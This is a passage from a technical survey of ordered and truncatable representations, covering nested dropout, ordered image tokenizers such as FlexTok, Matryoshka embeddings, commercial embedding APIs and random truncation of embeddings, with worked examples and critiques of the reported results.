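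Lastras and Berger (2001) prove in *All sources are nearly successively refinable* that, under squared error, a code refined in steps need never use more than half a bit per sample beyond the optimum at each step. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) takes this to mean that the conditions for refinability are not very restrictive. That is fair for codes that use several bits per sample, but image tokenizers use far fewer. FlexTok's full code has about 4,100 bits for an image with 196,608 colour values, or 0.02 bits per value. An excess of half a bit per value would be many times the length of the full code, so the theorem does not rule out a serious conflict between good prefixes and a good full code.

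### Flows and learned cut-offs

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns each data point into a latent vector of the same length. Training maximises the likelihood of the data, assuming the latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating the latent vectors leaves that distribution unchanged, so their dimensions have no particular order. Bekasov and Murray determine the rotation by adding a reconstruction loss with nested dropout, using the inverse of the network as the decoder.

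On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, training the flow to order its latents greatly improved reconstructions from fewer than 250 of the 1,024 latents. Reconstructions from two latents showed a generic, blurry item, and adding latents made them sharper and more detailed. A flow always reconstructs its input exactly from the full set of latents, so any harm from ordering has to show up in another measure. In this run, test log-likelihood was about 4% worse than the ordinary flow's. But all four variants with other settings did better than this run, and one was no worse than the ordinary flow. Bekasov and Murray suggest that results may vary a lot between runs, so the 4% figure is rough.

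The architecture also produced part of the order. The flow processes some latents at more levels than others, and even without nested dropout, the error fell suddenly once a prefix included the quarter of the latents that pass through every level.

*Variational Nested Dropout* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2021) learns the distribution of cut-offs from the data instead of fixing it by hand. It starts from a distribution in which unit i is kept with probability πᵢ if unit i − 1 was kept, and is dropped otherwise, so the overall chance of keeping unit i is the product of the first i probabilities. A hard cut gives no useful gradient for adjusting these probabilities, so during training the method replaces it with a "Downhill" distribution. Samples from this distribution are lists of multipliers that fall gradually from 1 towards 0, and lowering a temperature setting makes the fall more abrupt,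 closer to a hard cut.

If the network learned where to cut the code from reconstruction error alone, it would stop cutting, because the full code has the lowest error. Cui and colleagues include a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution over cut points, so a human choice still influences the order. In their tests, autoencoders trained this way reconstructed images better than the related methods and generated more varied images.

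### Stopping image generation early

Xu and colleagues wanted image generators that could stop at any time. Their generator produces a code one unit after another, and a decoder then turns the code into an image. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, producing the codes for 100,000 images took about 610 seconds and decoding them took only 24. Shortening the code by a given fraction therefore reduces the total time by nearly the same fraction.

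They used a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that replaces each vector in the code with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Normally each vector describes one patch of the image. When they applied nested dropout to these vectors, the first quarter of the code reconstructed only the top rows of the image. They therefore divided the encoder's output by channel. Each channel maps one learned feature over the entire image, so even the first channel can describe the whole image.

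Xu and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a trained classifier's features on real and generated images; lower is better. The ordered code had a better FID than an unordered one at every length from 20% to 100% of the full code, and 60–80% was enough for almost full quality. On CIFAR-10, ordering improved even the full code, which they attribute to a regularising effect. When heavily truncated, the unordered code gave worse reconstructions than PCA, although the network was far more expressive than PCA.

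The images gained overall structure first and local detail later, and speech recordings gained low frequencies first. Squared error should produce both results, because most of the variance in photographs and speech is at low frequencies.

### Ordered image tokenizers

An image tokenizer turns a picture into a sequence of tokens that a generator can predict one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Three recent tokenizers use nested dropout to order the sequence. *FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025) and Semanticist both use up to 256 tokens, which guide a decoder that generates the picture from random noise. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* uses 256 channels and an ordinary decoder.

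Bachmann and colleagues compared several distributions of cut-offs on small versions of FlexTok. The table gives the reconstruction FID (rFID) at three prefix lengths. The second column, calculated from each distribution, gives the average share of training steps that include a token from the second half of the sequence.

| Cut-offs in training | Steps with a second-half token | rFID, 4 tokens | rFID, 32 tokens | rFID, 256 tokens |
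|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always 256) | 100% | – | – | 3.28 |
| Uniform, rounded up to a power of two | 50% | 30.17 | 6.78 | 3.52 |
| Uniform | 25% | 19.97 | 6.48 | 4.01 |
| Powers of two, equally likely | 11% | 10.39 | 8.09 | 7.22 |

The nested dropout distribution that works best for four tokens works worst for all 256. The full-length rFID of 7.22 is more than twice the 3.28 without nested dropout, although Bachmann and colleagues call the regression slight. The regression could come from the conflict that successive refinement predicts. The later tokens could also be undertrained, since the full-length score worsens steadily as they get less training. Training the same models for longer would help to separate these explanations.

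*Channel-wise Vector Quantization* avoids most of the loss in reconstruction quality by applying nested dropout in only some training steps. With cut-offs drawn uniformly in 0%, 25% or 50% of steps, the full-length rFID was 2.60, 2.62 and 2.61. Ordering also made the codes much easier to generate. The score on GenEval, which tests whether generated pictures contain the requested objects with the right colours and positions, rose from 0.62 without nested dropout to 0.74 at 25% and 0.75 at 50%. The same treatment made reconstruction much worse in a patch-based tokenizer, raising its rFID from 4.84 to 15.32.

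The largest FlexTok model reached an rFID of 1.45 with 32 tokens (about 64 bytes). Images generated from 32 tokens had an FID (gFID) of 1.86. Semanticist reached an rFID of 0.72, but with all 256 tokens, each made of 16 unrounded numbers. Wen and colleagues sampled cut-offs uniformly and trained without nested dropout for the first 50 of 400 passes through the data. Their generator reached a gFID of 2.57 using the first 32 tokens, and they found that later tokens added little or made generation worse.

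### Blurred pictures and sharp guesses

The first tokens of FlexTok and Semanticist usually produce a sharp picture of roughly the right kind of thing, whereas Bekasov and Murray's first two latents produced a blur, mainly because the decoders differ.

A decoder minimizes squared error by returning the average of all the images that fit the prefix. Suppose a prefix specifies black and white stripes but not which stripes are black. If black is 0 and white is 1, a uniform grey has a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. A sharp guess is perfect half the time and wrong at every pixel otherwise, so its average error is 0.5. In general, a random choice among the images that fit has twice the squared error of their average. Training on squared error therefore favours blurry reconstructions, and the early units have to supply the broad areas of light and colour, where most of the error is.

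A diffusion decoder starts from noise and removes it in many steps, so it produces one plausible image instead of an average. FlexTok's rectified flow decoder works similarly. When Bachmann and colleagues replaced a squared-error decoder with a rectified flow, using complete, unordered codes, the images looked more natural (rFID fell from 51.27 to 32.85) but matched the originals less closely (mean absolute error rose from 0.059 to 0.083).

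Wen and colleagues say that ordinary tokenizers suffer from "semantic-spectrum coupling", in which each added token changes both what the picture shows and how much coarse and fine detail it has. They argue that a diffusion decoder fills in detail from low to high frequencies by itself, which leaves the tokens free to encode meaning. As evidence, they plot power spectra, which measure how much of an image's contrast is at each level of detail. Semanticist's reconstructions match the original image's spectrum even with short prefixes. Reconstructions from TiTok, an earlier tokenizer, do not match it that early, and they show recognisable content only after half to three quarters of the tokens.

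This comparison is weak evidence for the claim. TiTok was not built for truncation, so its decoder received inputs unlike any in its training, and the difference may come from the lack of nested dropout as much as from the type of decoder. A power spectrum also ignores where things are, so a sharp photograph of the wrong animal could have the same spectrum as the original. The spectra show that Semanticist's decoder produces natural-looking pictures at any length, but not whether the tokens encode meaning or layout, because a decoder can invent plausible broad shapes when the tokens don't specify which ones were in the original.

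Wen and colleagues tested the content of Semanticist's first two tokens more directly. They briefly showed people two pictures, one made from those tokens and one made by an image generator from a written caption of the original, and asked which was closer to the original. People chose each about equally often, so at a glance the two tokens conveyed roughly as much as a caption.

They also trained linear classifiers to read the object's category from the tokens. Accuracy peaked with a small number of tokens and then declined, which they attribute to later details obscuring the category. Bachmann and colleagues instead found that accuracy rose steadily, reaching 64.6% with all the tokens. They point out that a linear classifier can ignore unhelpful tokens. The decline in Semanticist therefore probably comes from how the classifier was trained or how it combined the tokens, and is not good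 evidence that later tokens lack category information.

Because of a second design choice, some of the meaning in the early tokens comes from another network rather than from ordering. Both tokenizers add a loss called REPA, which pushes the decoder's internal activations towards those of DINOv2, a vision network already good at recognising what pictures show. In FlexTok's tests, again without ordering, REPA improved the rFID from 23.28 to 5.98 but hardly changed the absolute error. In Semanticist, REPA made little difference when all the tokens were used but a large difference when only the first few were used.

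*Channel-wise Vector Quantization* does not use a diffusion decoder, and its rFID rises from 2.63 with all 256 channels to 4.05 with 128 and 30.24 with 32. The decoder is trained with an adversarial loss, which rewards realistic detail, but short prefixes made this loss unstable, so its weight is reduced as the prefix gets shorter. At 32 channels the weight is below 1% of its maximum, so most of the loss's effect on sharpness is lost when the code carries the least information.

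When this model generates an apple, the first channels give a red, round shape, and later ones add highlights and yellow speckles. The paper describes this as a progression from global semantics to fine detail, but an order by spatial frequency would look the same. FlexTok is a better candidate for an order by meaning. For a prompt asking for a corgi's head as an exploding nebula, the first two tokens gave an artistic picture of a dog, and later tokens added the breed and the background. The broad category came before the narrow one, but this is a single example. The systematic tests used ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include individual dog breeds, but did not compare whether broad categories can be identified from fewer tokens than narrow ones.

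## Embeddings trained to survive truncation

Matryoshka representation learning (MRL), named after Russian nesting dolls, applies prefix losses to the embeddings that classifiers and search engines use. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) introduced it so that one network could serve users with different computing resources.

A search engine compares each query with many stored vectors, so its memory and running time grow with the length of the embedding. An engineer who wants to offer ordinary embeddings in nine lengths has to train nine networks, run every document through all of them and store nine databases. With an ordered embedding, the engineer stores one vector per document and cuts it to the length needed.

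### The sum of losses

The main example is a classifier for ImageNet-1K, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard image network, ResNet50, turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers. A linear layer called the head turns these into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. MRL computes this loss for nine prefixes, whose lengths double from 8 to 2,048, and minimises

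L = c₈L₈ + c₁₆L₁₆ + … + c₂₀₄₈L₂₀₄₈.

Kusupati and colleagues set all the weights c to 1. Coordinates 1 to 8 contribute to all nine losses, and coordinates 1,025 to 2,048 contribute to only one.

Nested dropout would draw one of these lengths at random for each training example. MRL computes all nine losses every time, which adds little work because the network runs only once per image. The nine heads together need about 4 million multiplications, compared with about 4 billion operations for the network.

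In the basic version, each length has its own head, so the nine heads have about 4.1 million weights in total. A variant called MRL-E has a single head for the full length and uses the first m columns of its weights for a prefix of length m. This halves the memory for the heads, which is useful when there are millions of classes. Each coordinate also adds the same amount to the class scores at every length, whereas separate heads can weight coordinate 1 differently once coordinate 9 is available. This restriction lowers accuracy mainly at the shortest length, 8 numbers, where MRL-E reaches 56.7% and separate heads reach 66.6%. From 32 numbers upwards, the gap is below 0.6 percentage points.

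### A training step on four numbers

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat or dog using an embedding with four coordinates, with prefix losses at lengths 1, 2 and 4. A shared head, whose weights are all 1, adds up the coordinates in each prefix to get a total s. It gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a positive total favours "cat". The network maps a photograph of a cat to (1, −2, 2, 1).

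| Prefix | Score | Probability of "cat" | Loss | Push on each coordinate in the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| (1, −2, 2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The push is the rate at which the loss falls as a coordinate rises, which here equals 1 minus the probability of "cat". The full embedding gives the right answer, but the prefix of length two gives the wrong one, so the push from that prefix's loss is the largest.

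The first coordinate belongs to all three prefixes, so its total push is 0.27 + 0.73 + 0.12 = 1.12. The second receives 0.85, and the third and fourth receive 0.12 each. In real training, the optimiser changes the network's weights, which moves the embedding. If each coordinate moves by half its push, the new embedding is about (1.56, −1.57, 2.06, 1.06). The score of the two-number prefix rises from −1 to almost zero, and the sum of the three losses falls from 1.75 to 0.94.

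An ordinary training step would use only the loss at length four. Every coordinate would then rise by 0.06, and the two-number prefix would still have a score of −0.88.

### Contrastive training and renormalising

Models for text search usually learn from pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-Embedding*, describe a typical recipe for finding earlier patents relevant to a new one. They cut the query's vector and each document's vector to m numbers and rescale both to length 1. The dot product of the two is then their cosine similarity, sₘ. The prefix loss for a query q and its correct document d is

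Lₘ = −log [exp(sₘ(q, d)/τ) / Σ exp(sₘ(q, c)/τ)],

where the sum runs over d and a set of wrong documents, including those that belong to other queries in the same batch. This is the classification loss again, with documents in place of classes. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates close similarities. At their value of 0.1, a document whose similarity is higher by 0.2 gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability.

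Wu and colleagues train with only two lengths and minimise 0.6L₆₄ + 0.4L₁₀₂₄. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) uses the plain average of the losses at its chosen lengths.

Because training rescales each prefix separately, a user who truncates a finished embedding must also rescale what remains. Suppose documents A and B have the vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), both of length 1. If we keep two numbers and the query's prefix is (1, 0), the raw dot products are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so B ranks first. After rescaling, A's prefix becomes (1, 0) and its similarity rises to 1, while B's stays at 0.8, so A ranks first. Without rescaling, A ranks below B only because more of A's vector lies in the part we cut off.

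### Accuracy on ImageNet

Kusupati and colleagues compared MRL with fixed-feature models, networks trained separately at one small embedding size. They measured accuracy with the trained heads and with nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each test image the class of the most similar training image. For nearest-neighbour classification, they also compared MRL with ordinary 2,048-number embeddings shortened either by projecting them onto their leading directions with an SVD or by keeping an arbitrary subset of their coordinates.

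| Length | Head: MRL | Head: fixed-feature | Neighbour: MRL | Neighbour: fixed-feature | Neighbour: SVD | Neighbour: arbitrary subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.6% | 65.3% | 62.2% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 73.5% | 72.9% | 67.9% | 66.8% | 46.0% | 12.1% |
| 64 | 75.8% | 75.3% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 49.9% |
| 256 | 76.5% | 75.7% | 70.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| 512 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 70.8% | 70.2% | 71.1% | 68.8% |
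| 2,048 | 76.8% | 76.9% | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |

One MRL network therefore matches or beats eight separate small ones. Perhaps the losses on longer prefixes help the shared network learn features that also benefit the short ones. At full length, MRL lowers accuracy by 0.07 percentage points with the head and 0.22 with nearest neighbours. The sampling error for 50,000 test images is about 0.2 points, so this experiment shows no clear conflict between good prefixes and a good full embedding.

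In Kusupati and colleagues' results, MRL is far better than SVD at 8 and 16 numbers, but SVD is slightly better from 256 upwards. They nonetheless describe MRL as ahead of all the alternatives at every length. An engineer who needs only moderate shortening could multiply an ordinary embedding by a single matrix instead.

They also trained larger models, including ALIGN, which learns from 1.8 billion image-text pairs. Training several small versions would have taken a lot of compute, so at short lengths they compared MRL only with arbitrary subsets of coordinates, which are easy to beat. At full length, MRL's nearest-neighbour accuracy was within 0.2 points of the ordinary model's. But when ALIGN classified ImageNet pictures by matching them to class names, the MRL version scored 62.3% at full length and the ordinary version scored 66.4%. That loss is far larger than any in the ResNet50 table,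 so ordering can reduce accuracy even at full length.

### An average of 37 numbers

A short prefix is enough to classify many images. Kusupati and colleagues built a cascade that starts with the head for 8 numbers and accepts its answer if the top class's probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it tries 16 numbers, then 32, and so on. They chose the thresholds on 10,000 validation images and tested them on the other 40,000, averaging over 30 random splits. The cascade reached 76.3% accuracy with an average of about 37 numbers. They report this as a 14-fold reduction from a fixed-feature model of 512 numbers, which has about the same accuracy.

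Only part of that factor comes from stopping early. MRL reaches 76.3% with 128 numbers for every image, a quarter of 512, and the cascade then lowers the average to 37. The factor also depends on the target accuracy. A fixed-feature model of 64 numbers scores 75.3%, so accepting a loss of about one percentage point could give an eightfold reduction without any ordering.

The average of 37 counts only the last prefix tried. Including the lengths of the earlier prefixes raises it to 62. The cascade saves computation only in the head, because the network must produce the embedding in any case, and the head accounts for less than 0.1% of the computation for an ImageNet classification. A cascade would matter more with millions of classes.

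### Shortlisting with 16 numbers

Truncation helps more in practice with search, because the network runs once per query but the query's vector is compared with the whole database. In the main test, the database held the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, and the 50,000 validation images served as queries. A retrieved image counted as correct if it had the query's class. For each query, the system compared the first 16 numbers of every vector, kept the 200 closest images, and re-ranked them using all 2,048 numbers.

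The two-stage search was about as accurate as a full search. Its first result was correct for 70.90% of queries, compared with 70.97% for the full search. Its mean average precision over the top ten, which is higher when correct images are nearer the top of the list, was 65.27%, compared with 65.20%. The first stage takes 21 million operations, 128 times fewer than a full search, and re-ranking 200 images adds about 0.4 million.

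The gain in actual time is smaller. Kusupati and colleagues report a speed-up of about 14 times with HNSW, a graph-based index that finds approximate neighbours without reading the whole database. Their listed search times for all the queries are 2.05 seconds with 2,048 numbers per vector and 0.18 seconds with 16, a speed-up closer to 11 times. An exact index of the short vectors also takes 80 megabytes instead of 10 gigabytes, but the system must still store the full vectors for re-ranking.

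To avoid choosing the two lengths by hand, they also tried "funnel retrieval", which repeatedly shortens the list while lengthening the prefix. A funnel that went from 16 to 2,048 numbers as the list shrank from 200 images to 10 did about as well.

Short prefixes were less reliable on classes that the network had not trained on. Kusupati and colleagues collected 4.2 million images from 4,202 other ImageNet classes and ran the same search with the same network. Shortlisting with 16 numbers gave a mean average precision of 15.2%, compared with 17.2% for the full search. They needed 64 numbers to come close to the full search's precision, which reduced the speed-up to 6 times.

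### Choosing the lengths and weights

The best weights and lengths depend on which prefixes people will use. The headline results come from equal weights, but doubling the weight of the loss at length 8 raised accuracy there from 66.6% to 69.5% and changed accuracy at the longest lengths by at most 0.1 points. Also raising the weight at length 16 by half gave 73.9% at that length instead of 73.5%, but lowered full-length accuracy from 76.8% to 76.5%.

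Adding a loss at an even shorter length helped little and reduced accuracy at full length. With a prefix of 4 numbers, the network reached only 27% accuracy at that length, and its full-length accuracy fell to 76.4%. With 6 numbers, the figures were 59% and 76.1%. Full-length accuracy probably fell because a prefix too small to do the task still sends large gradients to the shared network.

The spacing of the lengths also affects accuracy. In one test the lengths rose from 8 to 2,048 in equal steps (8, 212, 416 and so on). Nearest-neighbour accuracy with 16 numbers fell from 67.9% to 61.1%, while accuracy at full length rose from 71.0% to 71.4%. Accuracy levels off quickly as an embedding grows, so evenly spaced lengths put most of the loss terms at lengths where accuracy has little room to improve.

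Users can also truncate embeddings to lengths between those used in training. The standard MRL network has a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 65.9% with 12 numbers, compared with 62.2% with 8 and 67.9% with 16. Each of the four extra numbers evidently carries some of the information that numbers 9 to 16 add.

Kusupati and colleagues also tried to order the embedding of an already trained ResNet50. Retraining only the heads left the embedding unchanged, so accuracy with 8 coordinates was 5%, about the same as with an arbitrary set of 8. Retraining the network's last block as well raised accuracy to 60%, compared with 66.6% for a network trained with prefix losses throughout.

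### Images that a short prefix gets right

For 4.6% of the ImageNet validation images, the full embedding gives the wrong class while at least one shorter prefix gives the right one, even though the full embedding contains all the prefixes. If a perfect selector chose the best length for each image, accuracy would be 81.5%.

Nine classifiers with slightly different errors will always have a better "best of nine" score than any one of them, and some of the disagreements must be near-ties, so this result doesn't show that 4.6% of images are intrinsically easier to classify with fewer numbers. The cascade also gained nothing from these images. Its accuracy levelled off at 76.6%, just below the full embedding's, so the probability of the top class was a poor guide to which length to trust.

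The pattern by class is more regular. In the MRL network, 244 of the 1,000 classes improved steadily with length, and another 177 improved and then declined by one or two images. A few, such as the Madagascar cat, got worse. Among the separately trained fixed-feature models, 950 classes showed no clear trend, as we would expect if each training run makes different errors. MRL's prefixes share a network and most of their content, so their errors change more gradually with length.

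Errors at short lengths often involve pictures with several objects, or close relatives such as two species of snake. Kusupati and colleagues also scored prefixes on broad categories, which is relevant to whether short prefixes carry general distinctions, a question discussed later.

### What the order is an order of

MRL as engineers normally use it is sparse-prefix training, which applies a loss at only a few lengths, whereas full-prefix training applies one at every length. With the nine ImageNet lengths, the blocks are coordinates 1–8, 9–16, 17–32 and so on up to 1,025–2,048. If the encoder ends in a linear layer, the coordinates within each block can rotate freely, as in the earlier example with lengths 2, 4 and 8. About a third of all pairs of coordinates share a block. Nothing in the loss puts coordinate 1,100 before coordinate 1,900 or makes either one mean the same thing in a second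 training run.

Talukder and colleagues tested the difference on linear autoencoders. On Fashion-MNIST, their sparse-prefix model had 32 coordinates and losses at lengths 4, 8, 16 and 32. Its prefixes spanned the same space as the leading principal directions at those lengths but not in between. The full-prefix model matched the principal directions closely throughout, though the match was slightly worse among the last coordinates, where neighbouring variances are almost equal.

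A loss at every length determines the individual coordinates only if all the lengths share a head, just as the prefixes of an autoencoder's code must share a decoder. Talukder and colleagues use a shared head, but basic MRL does not.

They then changed the loss to see whether the order would follow. Their second loss is based on the Fisher ratio, which for a given direction is

(variance between the class averages) / (variance within the classes).

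Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method, finds the directions with the highest ratios. With C classes, at most C − 1 directions can have a ratio above zero.

In the synthetic data, the strongest noise direction has a variance of 25 and a Fisher ratio of zero. The best class-separating direction has a variance of 0.05 between classes and 0.01 within them, for a total of about 0.06 and a Fisher ratio of 5. PCA would rank this direction about 30th, while LDA ranks it first. Full-prefix training recovered the PCA directions almost exactly with the reconstruction loss, and the LDA directions almost exactly with the Fisher loss. Both cases used the same kind of data and linear encoder, so the loss determined which directions came first.

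The Fisher result is slightly weaker in theory than the reconstruction result. Adding a multiple of the first coordinate to the second leaves every Fisher prefix loss unchanged, apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant. The losses therefore determine the space each prefix spans, but not quite the individual axes.

For a nonlinear test, Talukder and colleagues trained a small network to classify MNIST digits from 16 coordinates. They compared full-prefix training with a model that had no prefix losses but an ordered penalty, proportional to k times the size of coordinate k. For each model, they measured each coordinate's average absolute size and the accuracy of a classifier that used that coordinate alone. The rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.956 for the full-prefix model and 0.850 for the penalised model. The full-prefix model needed about three coordinates to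 approach its final accuracy, and the penalised model needed about six.

This modestly supports the claim that the order follows usefulness for the task. With only 16 coordinates, swapping two that are six ranks apart could produce the whole difference between 0.956 and 0.850. The penalty was also Talukder and colleagues' own method and had no track record, so beating it is a weak test. Although they say that prefix losses reward each coordinate for being useful in isolation, only the first coordinate appears alone in training. The high correlation is an empirical finding about this network, so the loss does not guarantee it.

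In the test closest to practical use, with the Fisher loss on real images from Fashion-MNIST, none of the methods recovered the LDA directions well. Training with either set of prefix losses levelled off above the best possible loss, while the ordinary model and the two models with ordered penalties reached it. Talukder and colleagues attribute the failure to the Fisher loss being harder to optimise than squared error. That is plausible, but it means that the prefix losses made the problem harder, and that clean recovery with a supervised loss was shown only on synthetic data.

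The ImageNet experiments also suggest that the order is specific to the training task. Kusupati and colleagues tested their embeddings on FLUID, a benchmark that mixes ImageNet classes with new ones. Shortening the MRL embedding from 2,048 numbers to 64 had the following effect.

| Classes | Accuracy with 2,048 | Accuracy with 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, more than 50 test-stream examples | 85.6% | 84.5% |
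| Seen in training, fewer than 50 | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| New, more than 50 | 36.8% | 27.6% |
| New, fewer than 50 | 12.9% | 6.2% |

They suggest that classes with few examples need more numbers. The table better fits the explanation that whether the network trained on a class matters most, because rare classes from the training set lose little accuracy, while common new classes lose a quarter of theirs. A fixed-feature model of 64 numbers has the same weakness, so prefix losses did not cause it, but they did not prevent it. The first 64 numbers hold the information that separates the 1,000 training classes, and information that would separate other things comes later or is missing.

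The shared-head variant, which does most to give each coordinate a fixed meaning, generalises worst. At full length, its overall accuracy on FLUID is 47.2%, compared with 52.2% for separate heads and 52.7% for an ordinary model, although all three are within 0.4 points of each other on ImageNet.

### Embedding models in use

Truncatable embeddings are now a standard commercial product. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide says that both text-embedding-3 models use the MRL technique. The small model returns 1,536 numbers by default and the large one 3,072, and users can shorten either with a parameter. On MTEB, a benchmark that averages many text tasks, the large model scores 64.6% at full length. Cut to 256 numbers, it still beats the full 1,536-number embedding of an older OpenAI model, which scores 61.0%, so truncation lowers its score by less than 3.6 points. Part of its advantage over the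 older model comes from a better network.

Google offers two models trained with MRL, gemini-embedding-001 for text and the newer Gemini Embedding 2, which also accepts images, video and audio. Both return 3,072 numbers by default. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* page gives a range of 128 to 3,072 and recommends 768, 1,536 or 3,072. Gemini Embedding 2 rescales shortened vectors automatically. Users of gemini-embedding-001 have to rescale them themselves, as does anyone who cuts OpenAI's vectors by hand.

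Google's *Embeddings* guide gives scores for gemini-embedding-001 at different embedding lengths. The table shows them beside results for a smaller, specialised model from *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), which finds program code from plain-language descriptions. That model is scored by nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant results are nearer the top of the first ten.

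| Length | gemini-embedding-001, MTEB | 1C code search, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 68.16 | – |
| 1,536 | 68.17 | – |
| 768 | 67.99 | 0.599 (full length) |
| 512 | 67.55 | 0.600 |
| 256 | 66.19 | 0.598 |
| 128 | 63.31 | 0.584 |
| 64 | – | 0.560 |
| 32 | – | 0.503 |

Google's claim that users can shorten its embeddings without losing quality is fair down to 768 numbers, but at 256 the score drops by about 2 points. That is more than the gap between Google's two generations of model, which score 68.4 (gemini-embedding-001) and 69.9 (its successor) at full length on the multilingual version of MTEB, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* page. The code-search model loses almost nothing at 256 numbers, so the safe length depends on the model and the task.

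*WeMM-Embedding* (2026), a report on WeChat's model for text, images and video, finds that truncating embeddings from 2,048 numbers to 256 preserves 98.7% of full-length performance on image and video tasks and more than 97% on pictures of documents. The openly available Qwen3-Embedding models also support truncation. According to *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026), the versions with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters led their size classes on the MTEB leaderboard in July 2025.

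Engineers can combine truncation with quantization, which stores each number less precisely. Cutting an embedding from 1,024 numbers to 128 shrinks it by a factor of 8, and storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks it by another factor of 4, for a total factor of 32. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* recommends this combination because it needs no extra fitting step, but does not claim that it beats PCA at the same compression. That caution is sensible given how well SVD did on ImageNet at 256 numbers and above.

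A figure such as "98% of performance retained" also needs a comparison with an ordinary embedding cut to the same length. *Matryoshka Embeddings*, a page in the documentation of the popular software library Sentence Transformers, compares two versions of the same model, a Matryoshka version trained with prefix losses and an ordinary version trained without them. Both were tested on how well they predicted human ratings of the similarity between sentences. With embeddings cut to 8.3% of their full length, the Matryoshka model kept 98.37% of its full-length performance and the ordinary model kept 96.46%.

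## Truncation that works without any ordering

The ordinary model in the Sentence Transformers comparison lost little performance when its embeddings were cut to a twelfth of their length, although it was never trained on prefixes. An embedding can remain useful after truncation either because training put the most useful information first or because the information is spread so evenly that any large enough set of coordinates contains most of it. In the second case, the embedding can be truncated even though its coordinates have no order.

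### Why any coordinates will do

Suppose an embedding has 1,000 coordinates, each either +1 or −1. A query matches document A on 800 coordinates and document B on 650. Cosine similarity is the share of coordinates that match minus the share that differ, which is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so A ranks first.

If we keep 100 coordinates at random, we should find about 80 agreements with A and 65 with B, each give or take 4 or 5. If the two documents' disagreements with the query are unrelated, B overtakes A in less than 1% of draws. With 10 coordinates, B overtakes A in about 15% of draws and ties in another 15%. As in an opinion poll, the reliability of the result depends mainly on the sample size. The first 100 coordinates are no better than the last 100 if the agreements are scattered evenly.

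Random projections extend this idea to any set of vectors. A random projection applies the same random rotation to every vector and keeps the first m coordinates. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that this nearly preserves every distance between the vectors if m is large enough. The required m grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors and does not depend on their original number of coordinates.

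The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is too conservative to explain what happens in practice. For a million vectors and an error of at most 20% in each squared distance, a standard version of its bound requires about 3,200 coordinates, which is more than most embeddings have. But the lemma limits the error for all half a trillion pairs, while a search engine only needs to keep the right documents near the top of its results.

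Ordinary training leaves the rotation of an embedding arbitrary, so truncating the embedding should resemble a random projection, but only roughly. The rotation is not drawn at random, and a few coordinates may take extreme values.

### Deleting half of an embedding

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) tested six text encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They removed either the last coordinates or a random selection, repeating the random removal ten times. The table shows the percentage of full-length performance that remained after randomly removing 50% of the coordinates, and after using PCA to reduce the embeddings to the same size.

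| Encoder | Retrieval: random half | Retrieval: PCA | Classification: random half | Classification: PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

The reported loss of less than 10% holds for every encoder except Contriever in retrieval. Removing the last coordinates gave very similar curves to removing random ones, and the ten random cuts differed little from one another. Five of the six encoders kept more than 80% of their original performance until about 80% of the coordinates were removed.

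Takeshita and colleagues considered three explanations from earlier research: the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, many coordinates are correlated, or a few outlier coordinates dominate the embedding. Each encoder had between 1 and 32 outliers, and removing them hardly changed the scores. To test the other two explanations, they trained BERT and T5 encoders and saved copies along the way. Training spread the vectors out and weakened the correlations, but halving the embedding lowered the scores by about the same amount throughout. They conclude that an inefficient use of space is not the cause.

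That conclusion is too strong, because coordinates can be redundant even when no two of them are noticeably correlated. If 1,000 coordinates are random mixtures of 80 independent numbers, the correlation between two of them is typically only about 0.09 in absolute value, but any 80 of them determine the rest.

The paper's own explanation is that embeddings contain many "degrading dimensions", coordinates whose removal improves the score. It reports 430 among E5-large's 1,024 coordinates in classification, spread evenly along the vector. A random cut would therefore remove harmful coordinates along with helpful ones. But removing any one of these coordinates leaves E5-large's score between about 0.7140 and 0.7146, and with effects this small, many removals will seem to help by luck.

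The overlap between datasets does not rule out luck either. More than 20% of MPNet's coordinates were degrading in five of 13 retrieval datasets. If every coordinate had an independent 40% chance of being degrading in each dataset, we would expect 22%.

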